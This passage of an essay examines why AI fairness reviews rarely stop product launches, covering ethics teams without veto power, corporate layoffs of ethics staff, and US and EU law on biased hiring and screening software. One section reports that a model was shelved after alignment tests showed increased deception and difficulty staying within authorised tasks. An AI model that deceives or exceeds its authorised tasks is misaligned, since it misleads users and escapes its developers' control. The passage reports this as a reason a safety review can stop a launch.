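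Adding more general principles doesn't fill the gap, since engineers already have plenty. *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024), a review of 38 studies, cites one review that covered 84 sets of principles and guidelines, and another that found vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge to be significant obstacles.

A testable requirement specifies the groups, the measure, the permitted gap and the data. For the lender it might read: "Among past borrowers who repaid, the system must flag women and men at rates within two percentage points of each other, measured on loans left out of training." Someone still has to choose and defend the measure, but a tester can now determine whether the system passes. A participant in Boufaied and colleagues' study used a simpler test for a chatbot, which had to give equal results when Christians and Muslims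 asked the same question.

The wording of a requirement also determines how much data the team needs. Suppose the lender flags about 12.5% of the borrowers who repay. If the test includes 400 men and 400 women who repaid, the measured gap between them has a margin of error of 4.6 points in either direction, so the team could not reliably check a two-point limit. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 2,100 such borrowers of each sex. A team that writes its requirement after gathering the data may find that it has too few women to check it.

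## Who has the power to stop a launch

A fairness requirement protects people only if someone can hold back a product that fails it. In technology companies, that power usually belongs to product managers, who control the schedule and budget, and to the executives above them. Ethics teams can test a product and recommend changes, but they can rarely stop its launch.

Much of the evidence comes from three interview studies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). The interviewees describe much the same obstacles, but they give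 only one side, and people who lost arguments with product managers may not judge fairly who was right. Ali and colleagues also approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

### What companies reward

Technology companies commonly judge staff by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness is rarely one of them. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Another had interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its products unrestricted than by restricting them, but he never saw any. The company didn't ask for similar proof that its products were harmless.

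Successful ethics work is also hard to measure, because its result is a harm that didn't happen. Of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers couldn't work out how to present it in their performance reviews. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to be deployed.

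Ranking faults by the number of users affected puts small groups at a disadvantage. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to justify projects that would help only a small share of users. Suppose a voice assistant fails for 20% of people with a certain accent, who make up 5% of its users. That fault affects 1% of all users. A second fault affects 2% of users, whatever their accent. A team using this ranking will fix the second fault first, even though users with the accent are ten times as likely to experience the first.

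According to Ali and colleagues, a study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) traced such conflicts to three beliefs common in technology companies: that technology can solve social problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that the market should decide. Under the third belief, a fairness fix has to pay for itself. The second may explain why some managers see no need for outside advice. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely surfaced. However, academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

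### Advice without a veto

One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees joined a major project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

Ethics staff generally had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with anybody's plans. At one company, they built a fairness measure into the system that product teams use to test changes, but couldn't make the teams act on the results. At another, they wanted a new generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests whose results people might misuse. The product team considered answering these requests a selling point and kept the feature, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. In some cases, ethics staff knew before a launch about faults that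 later dominated the news, but the company had not prioritized fixing them.

Outside auditors have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out.

Some companies choose to give reviewers more than an advisory role. Ahlawat and colleagues describe release procedures with several checkpoints, at which named people must approve the product and can require essential changes before it goes out. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where every project starts with an impact assessment. If the assessment shows that the use is sensitive, a committee must approve the project.

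Rakova and colleagues put the question to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups proposed giving oversight committees, board members and investors a veto that nobody could overrule, and extending it to ordinary employees through whistleblower protections. They wanted the veto to cover whether to build a system at all, a question teams often skip. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising.

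### Persuading one team at a time

An ethics team without authority has to find product teams willing to work with it. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed spent a lot of time looking for people who would let them try an idea on their product. Another had to write programs to collect data from the company's own product because the product team had not given the ethics staff proper access for testing.

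Ethics work calls for tact, and one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees almost never says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, offering instead to help them make a better product. This often works, but the ethics team ends up spending its time on the most receptive colleagues, whose products may not be the riskiest. If the reviewers can only advise, a product team also loses little by waiting until there is no time to take the advice, which helps to explain why teams come to ethics review so late.

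Many employees may not know that their company has a responsible AI team to consult. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of such a team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. The ten were the researchers' own contacts, so the result is only weak evidence.

Others know about the review but don't think it concerns them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates and training material and coached people in using them. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the researchers attended. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its templates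 after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate reply was that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame, because people who have read about bias mostly in terms of race and sex may assume that a project involving neither is safe. The researchers therefore used a language model to write short, alarming stories about the system each person was building. In their example, a program schedules lift repairs by how often people use each lift, and so neglects the one that a disabled employee depends on. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new kinds of harm. The experiment measured attention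 during a single exercise, and it is unknown whether anyone later changed a product. A worried data scientist also still needs a manager's permission to delay a launch.

### Personal risk and reorganisation

People who push harder than this can damage their careers. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that calling loudly for more caution "was a risky thing to do". Another had started the ethics work at his company but left. He expected that he would have to tell teams to cancel a product, without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if they took it badly. Interviewees said the pressure was worse for women and people from ethnic minorities, who often do this work because they have experienced discrimination.

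Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after the interview. Technology companies were cutting staff of all kinds at the time, so these layoffs don't prove that employers were punishing them. But ethics staff are easy to cut because they don't own a product that earns money. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a colleague was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

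Frequent reorganisations also weaken ethics teams, though less visibly. The intern who looked for proof of harm had three different bosses in three months, and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Every company loses some knowledge when it moves people around, but ethics teams lose more than most because their influence rests on personal relationships. If a product manager has promised to test for bias before each release, the testing may stop when that manager leaves, whereas a rule in the release procedure would still apply to the successor.

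### Somebody else's component

The power to stop a launch is even more scattered when several organisations build a product. An employer may use a hiring tool that combines one company's data, another's language model and a third's software. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, their abilities or their job. They tended to leave such questions to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

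Widder and Nafus blame the habit of building software from standard components. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that this lets people build large systems without anyone having to understand every part. It also splits up the knowledge a reviewer needs. The engineer who adapts a model may not know whether its training data was biased or how the customer will use the model.

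The last organisation in the chain can't easily make up for this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. They may not realise they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when components work together. For example, each company could defend its own decision, but if a data supplier removed applicants' sex to prevent discrimination, the software company would be unable to compare error rates for men and women.

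Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, write that AI supply chains lack the practices that let other industries isolate and correct faults. A car maker can trace a bad brake to its supplier and replace the part, but a bias in a language model passes into every product built on it and may look different in each. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists such chains among nine conditions that leave nobody answerable for harm, and notes that this also happens within a single organisation when several teams share responsibility.

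In the hiring example, the employer can still stop its own launch by refusing to use the tool, but it has less information for making that decision than anyone else in the chain.

### The teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Between 2020 and 2023 four large companies dismissed, dissolved or dispersed well-known ethics staff. They gave different reasons.

Google lost both leaders of its ethical AI team within three months. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, but Gebru said Google had fired her. In February 2021 the company dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who later assessed Rotterdam's fraud model for journalists. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules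 by moving confidential documents out of the company.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff the following week, including nearly all of a team that studied the fairness of its algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, had led the team. Musk said there was no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. The company cut it to seven in a 2022 reorganisation and laid off the remaining members in early 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that March. According to Platformer, a manager had told the team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in a central office that sets its rules.

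Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and said similar work would continue elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it broke up a separate Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. It said it would keep investing in responsible development.

Ethics staff who move into product teams hear about plans early, but they may then report to the managers whose launches they are supposed to question. The closures at Microsoft and Meta could therefore have made review both earlier and weaker, and a count of ethics staff would not show either change.

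*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all four still had public commitments and some system for overseeing responsible AI. Microsoft's was among the more developed, with a written standard and formal reviews. The study did not cover Twitter, now called X. It relies on public documents, which describe the committees but seldom record whether one has ever refused a product.

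### Publicity, competition or a division of labour

Critics often call corporate ethics "ethics washing", meaning that a company publishes principles and hires experts to improve its reputation and avoid regulation, without intending to change its products. Ethics teams' lack of authority fits this account, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have no reason to give them a veto. The account fits less well with the experience of one participant in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), whose company did ethics work but kept quiet about it for fear that journalists would find fault with it, so publicity can't have been the purpose there. Ethics staff at other companies have also won real changes, though not consistently.

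Frimpong proposes a different explanation, "ethics suppression", in which a company's review may be sincere but loses influence as competition speeds up development. Reviewers get less time, find it harder to raise concerns with senior staff, and share responsibility with legal, policy and engineering departments. Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews support part of this. Some product teams stopped cooperating with ethics staff under economic pressure, and companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products.

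The evidence for suppression as a general pattern is weaker. Frimpong chose companies with strong competition and past public controversies, so the study had no calmer company for comparison, and one researcher did all the coding. Microsoft showed less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, yet Frimpong still counts it as an example of the risk. It's hard to see what company behavior would count against the theory. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees already lacked authority in late 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT set off the race in generative AI, so ethics review at many companies may have had little influence to lose when the race began.

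Some ethics staff don't regard their lack of authority as a failure. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees saw their job as providing information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and benefit to users. One, though frustrated by the compromises, said that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". There is a good argument for this view. A reviewer who gets blamed for every harm but gets no credit for useful products will tend to block too much. For example, if a hospital's software finds more sick patients in every group but helps some groups more than others, withdrawing it could leave everyone worse off.

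But a division of labour works only if the person who decides has a reason to take both sides seriously. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has no such reason, and the people whom the product treats unfairly have no part in the decision. A company could keep the division and remove much of the conflict of interest by having someone else settle disagreements, such as an executive who answers for harms as well as sales. Companies with named approvers have partly done this.

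These explanations can all be true of the same company. Executives may have founded an ethics team for the publicity, its members may do honest work, and a product manager may overrule them for defensible reasons one time and to meet a deadline the next.

### The business case for review

Ethics staff who can't give orders try to show that review benefits the company. Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in 2023 about what had persuaded their employers to take review more seriously. All of them mentioned fear of bad press, and several kept lists of other companies' failures to show to managers. Nearly all mentioned fines and other legal risks. Customers mattered too, especially in banking and health care. A participant from a small hiring company said the company would not make a profit unless underserved communities trusted it. Smaller companies that can't afford to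 compete on the size of their models can also try to stand out by being more responsible.

Each of these reasons has limits. Companies get bad press only for harms that journalists notice. Customers are often not the people harmed, as when an employer buys hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants. A company can easily stand out as responsible when nobody agrees on what that means, and one participant said "you don't have to do much". Ethics budgets also tend to grow in good years and shrink in bad ones. Fear of lawsuits can even discourage review, because measuring bias creates records that could embarrass the company in court.

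The business case can also favour launching a product with a known fault. Suppose a delay to fix the fault would cost $2 million in lost sales, while launching without the fix carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost $20 million. The expected cost of the scandal is $1 million, so the company saves money by launching. The number of people the fault would harm affects this calculation only through the chance that someone finds out.

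Wang and colleagues wanted to learn what had worked in the past, so their study is a better guide to which arguments have succeeded than to how often they succeed. One participant from the finance industry doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets".

### A launch that OpenAI stopped

Leaders can give review the power to stop a launch when they want to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the tests showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The model was nearly ready and OpenAI was competing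 hard with Anthropic and Google, so review can stop a launch even when it comes late and competition is strong. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Fairness findings have sometimes changed products. In 2021 Twitter's ethics team found that the software that cropped users' photographs slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter began to show most photographs uncropped. But the software was already in use, and the company lost little by removing it. Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool before relying on it, though the tool was also bad at finding good candidates. Neither company gave up a flagship product because it worked badly for one group while working well for most customers. Such a case may exist without being public, since companies rarely announce what they decide not to launch.

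OpenAI's public writing suggests that it gives safety more attention than ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles that the company published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Word counts are weak evidence about decisions, because a company can classify bias testing as safety work.

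There are better reasons to expect fairness to carry less weight. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions endangers every customer and the company that runs it, but one that rates speakers of one dialect as less intelligent may satisfy nearly all of its customers, and the applicants it marks down will probably never know. OpenAI also had a standard that the model could fail, whereas many teams haven't agreed on how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

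A product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get a fix done if it would noticeably hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future. Another interviewee said that a single lawyer can override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling a change a legal requirement.

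## What the law requires before and after deployment

A lawyer who says the law requires a fairness fix can override a product manager, but the law seldom requires one in advance. Anti-discrimination law works mainly through liability. People can sue once a system has harmed them, and until then the organisation decides whether to test it. Some newer laws require organisations to check a system before using it on anyone. The United States relies mostly on liability, while the European Union has adopted broad duties that apply before deployment, most of which are not yet in effect.

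### How plaintiffs prove disparate impact

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a plaintiff must first show a significant disparity that affects a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between the two. Only then does the employer have to show that the practice is job-related.

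Whether a disparity is statistically significant depends heavily on how many people applied. Suppose a screening tool passes 20% of applicants under 40 and 16% of older ones. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 46% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would 2% of the time, which meets the usual standard for significance. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so evidence of a disparity has to come from the records of the employer or the software company.

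Causation is harder to prove. The gap might come from the employer's degree requirement, or from recruiters who turned down people the tool had recommended. An expert could separate these causes by rerunning the software on the same applications with only the ages changed, as researchers do with names. This test requires access to the software, which plaintiffs usually get only by court order.

Employers can defend against age claims more easily than race or sex claims. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer can justify an age gap by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age. The plaintiff cannot then win by proposing a less harmful alternative, although a plaintiff in a race or sex case could.

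### Whether a software company can be sued

The leading American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. The requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

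Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, a type of business the discrimination laws cover, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He tried again with two more theories, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted one, based on the laws' definition of "employer," which includes an employer's agents. Lin ruled that a company can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

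Lin's ruling doesn't cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, because they recommend some applicants and reject others. Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

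She also described a hypothetical case in which nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be. The vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intentionally discriminated. Mobley had argued that the company knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The case has since rested on disparate impact.

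None of this shows the tools discriminate. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. Lin thought a hundred rejections across many industries did, especially when some arrived in the middle of the night. At trial, one man's rejections would be weak evidence of a difference between groups, and an email sent at 1:50 a.m. shows at most that something was automated, possibly a simple rule about qualifications.

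### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for approval as low. Lin reasoned that the same evidence could show, for everyone in the group, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

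Three rulings in 2026 settled more of what the case could cover:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026).
- In June, she allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She also ruled that California law can protect applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).
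- By early July, she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, because an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

Because the courts disagree, a higher court may eventually side with Workday. The age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, could then fail regardless of the evidence about the software.

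### The motion to break up the collective

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another scores how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

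To qualify for the collective, applicants must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. That may well be true, but applicants cannot know which features an employer had switched on, and Workday and its customers are far better placed to find out.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used one of the features and at nearly 500 that did not. But the plaintiffs joined a lawsuit about being rejected, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers whether or not the software was biased. The argument would be strong if it compared rejection rates among all applicants.

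Workday's argument about missing data is more damaging to the plaintiffs. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from the company does not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. An expert could estimate age from graduation dates, but this would probably understate any gap. Missing records make it hard for companies to test for bias and for plaintiffs to prove it.

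If Lin grants the motion, the members will have to sue individually, and few could afford an expert to analyse a vendor's software over one rejection. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley first sued. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and no court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantage anyone, whether Workday acted as the employers' agent, or whether its scores are related to the jobs.

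### SafeRent's settlement

Tenants in Massachusetts got a result sooner, by settling. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a government voucher that would pay much of her rent, applied for a flat in 2021. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the landlord's minimum of 443, and the landlord turned her down. She and other applicants sued in 2022. They argued that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and on debts unrelated to rent, while ignoring the vouchers.

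The complaint describes the same kind of mistake as in the hospital tool that predicted cost. A landlord wants to know whether the tenant's rent will be paid, and a poor credit record is weaker evidence about that when a public agency pays most of the rent.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge allowed the federal housing claims to proceed. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for legal fees. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. A lawsuit over past harm thus led to a duty to check the score before using it, but only for one company and after several years of use. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory, and other companies cannot be sure what the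 law requires of them.

### Meta's employees and the problem of proof

Workers may find it even harder to learn how a system treated them. Twenty-six Meta employees sued in July 2026 over the company's plan to lay off nearly 8,000 people. They claimed that Meta had used AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, including a productivity score based on keystrokes, emails and browsing history. All of them had taken protected medical or family leave, according to Fortune (2026), and they argue that nobody can build up such scores while on leave. If the software counts activity over six months, for example, an employee who was away for three can reach only about half the score of an equally productive colleague.

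The reasoning is sound if Meta used the scores in that way. Meta says it did not, and that people made all the decisions. Judge William Orrick refused to issue a temporary order blocking the layoffs. He said he had to accept Meta's account because the employees, who "were not in the rooms where it happened," had no evidence against it. He left open the possibility of a longer-lasting order if they found evidence of how Meta had used AI, and set a hearing for August.

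The employees had also signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. Such agreements cover most American workers, as Wiessner explains in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* They prevent class actions and keep the evidence confidential, so an employee who proves that a system discriminates cannot share the proof with colleagues. Applicants have signed no such agreement with Workday, which is one reason the case against it has progressed this far.

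Some lawyers avoid having to prove bias by suing over secrecy instead. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold AI, another maker of hiring software, for allegedly compiling reports on them without their knowledge. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes the suit as a consumer-reporting claim. The applicants can win it without showing a gap between groups. But a victory would mainly give people notice of such reports, and a company could comply while its scores remained biased.

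### The legal risk of testing

In theory, liability encourages companies to test, because a company that finds a fault early can repair it before anyone sues. But a bad test result can also become the plaintiff's best evidence. For example, an internal report showing that a tool passes far fewer Black applicants establishes much of what the plaintiff has to prove.

Liability encourages a company to test its tool for bias only when victims have a fair chance of proving their case without the company's own results. Suppose that a tool is biased and that losing a lawsuit would cost the company $10 million. If the company never tests the tool, there is a 5% chance that someone proves the bias, for an expected cost of $500,000. If it tests the tool and does nothing, the test results raise the chance to 30% and the expected cost to $3 million. Repairing the tool would cost $1 million, so never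 testing is cheapest. If outsiders had a 15% chance of proving the bias on their own, the expected cost of not testing would rise to $1.5 million, and the company would do better to test and repair the tool.

Some companies ask their lawyers to commission tests, in the hope that the results will count as confidential legal advice. American lending law protects lenders more directly, by letting them keep the results of a voluntary self-test out of court if they correct the likely violations they find. But the protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as customers, so it excludes analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would usually check a scoring model.

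Correcting a disparity late can also be risky. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion, then threw out the results because almost nobody who qualified was Black or Hispanic. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. The city needed strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case, and it had none. In 1991 Congress had also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

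The majority in *Ricci* added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. An employer that compares several prediction targets before it buys a tool therefore faces less legal risk than one that overturns a list of successful candidates. It is less clear how far the ruling limits changes to a model already in use. Pauline Kim argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling lets an employer revise a biased model for future applicants, because they have no claim to be judged by the old one.

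Legislators can encourage companies to test for bias by letting it count in their favor. Under California rules in force since October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. Connecticut's human rights commission may also weigh such evidence, though Mills notes that testing does not guarantee protection. These rules leave a company with no test results in a weaker position, but they don't help one that finds a problem and ignores it.

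Workday says it rigorously tests its tools to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The statement includes no test results, so applicants cannot judge the claim.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

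The audit centres on the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share of the group it selects most often. Here is how that might look for four groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 800 | 216 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 400 | 104 | 26% | 0.87 |
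| Black women | 400 | 84 | 21% | 0.70 |

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Women would pass with a ratio of 0.87 if the auditor compared only the sexes, and Black applicants would pass with 0.82 if the auditor compared only the races. The low figure for Black women appears only because the law also requires auditors to compare combinations of race and sex.

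When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, a tool could put half of the men and half of the women above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1.0, and still place hardly any women in the top tenth.

Local Law 144 also doesn't cover age or disability, so a company could pass every audit and still face age claims like those against Workday. The ratio compares selection rates, not errors, so the hospital tool that passed over sicker Black patients would have looked favourable to them on that measure. The law sets no minimum ratio either. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although rejected applicants could use that figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

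Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and the city's rules exclude a tool if its output does not outweigh the other criteria in the decision. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by concluding that its recruiters do not rely on the software that much, and outsiders cannot check. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private.

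Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the city's efforts ineffective. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. According to Mills, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day counted separately, but they do little to deter companies if the city doesn't look for violations.

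### The European Union's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act starts much earlier in a system's life. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit, welfare, education and policing, and places most of the duties on developers. Several of them match the sources of bias in earlier cases:

- **Target and data:** developers must record their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and must examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination. A developer that used cost to measure the need for care would have to put that assumption in writing.
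- **Protected traits:** they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, if other data would not be enough.
- **Testing:** they must test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance.
- **Human oversight:** the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.
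- **Feedback loops:** if the system keeps learning in use, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs shape its future inputs.

Deployers have duties too. Public bodies, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Private employers generally don't have to, but they must tell workers before using such a system on them. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the limit is whichever is higher.

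Developers usually check their own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products that already need approval, such as medical devices. The Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is too large, so a hiring company could choose a lenient threshold, document it carefully and pass its own test.

*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis (Deman, 2026), argues that the Act is best understood as product-safety law. The Act treats bias as a technical fault and leaves existing European law to decide whether the result is discrimination. The thesis also finds a gap in how the Act handles emergent bias, which appears only in use. The product-safety reading is persuasive and helps explain why the Act sets no limit on unequal outcomes. The claim about emergent bias needs some qualification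 because developers must also monitor their systems after sale, though that monitoring depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The amended Act sets 2 December 2027 as the start for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date, including old ones that may never have been tested, are mostly exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Public authorities will still have to bring theirs into line eventually.

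### American rules in late 2026

While Europe was postponing its new duties, the US federal government was withdrawing from enforcing existing rules against disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directs agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The consumer finance regulator also moved to drop the doctrine from its lending rules.

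Private plaintiffs can still sue, and Lin approved the Workday collective three weeks after the order. But the EEOC's withdrawal matters, partly because arbitration agreements between workers and employers do not bind the agency, as the Supreme Court held in 2002. The EEOC could therefore have taken a case like Meta's to open court and demanded the company's records. It had supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government.

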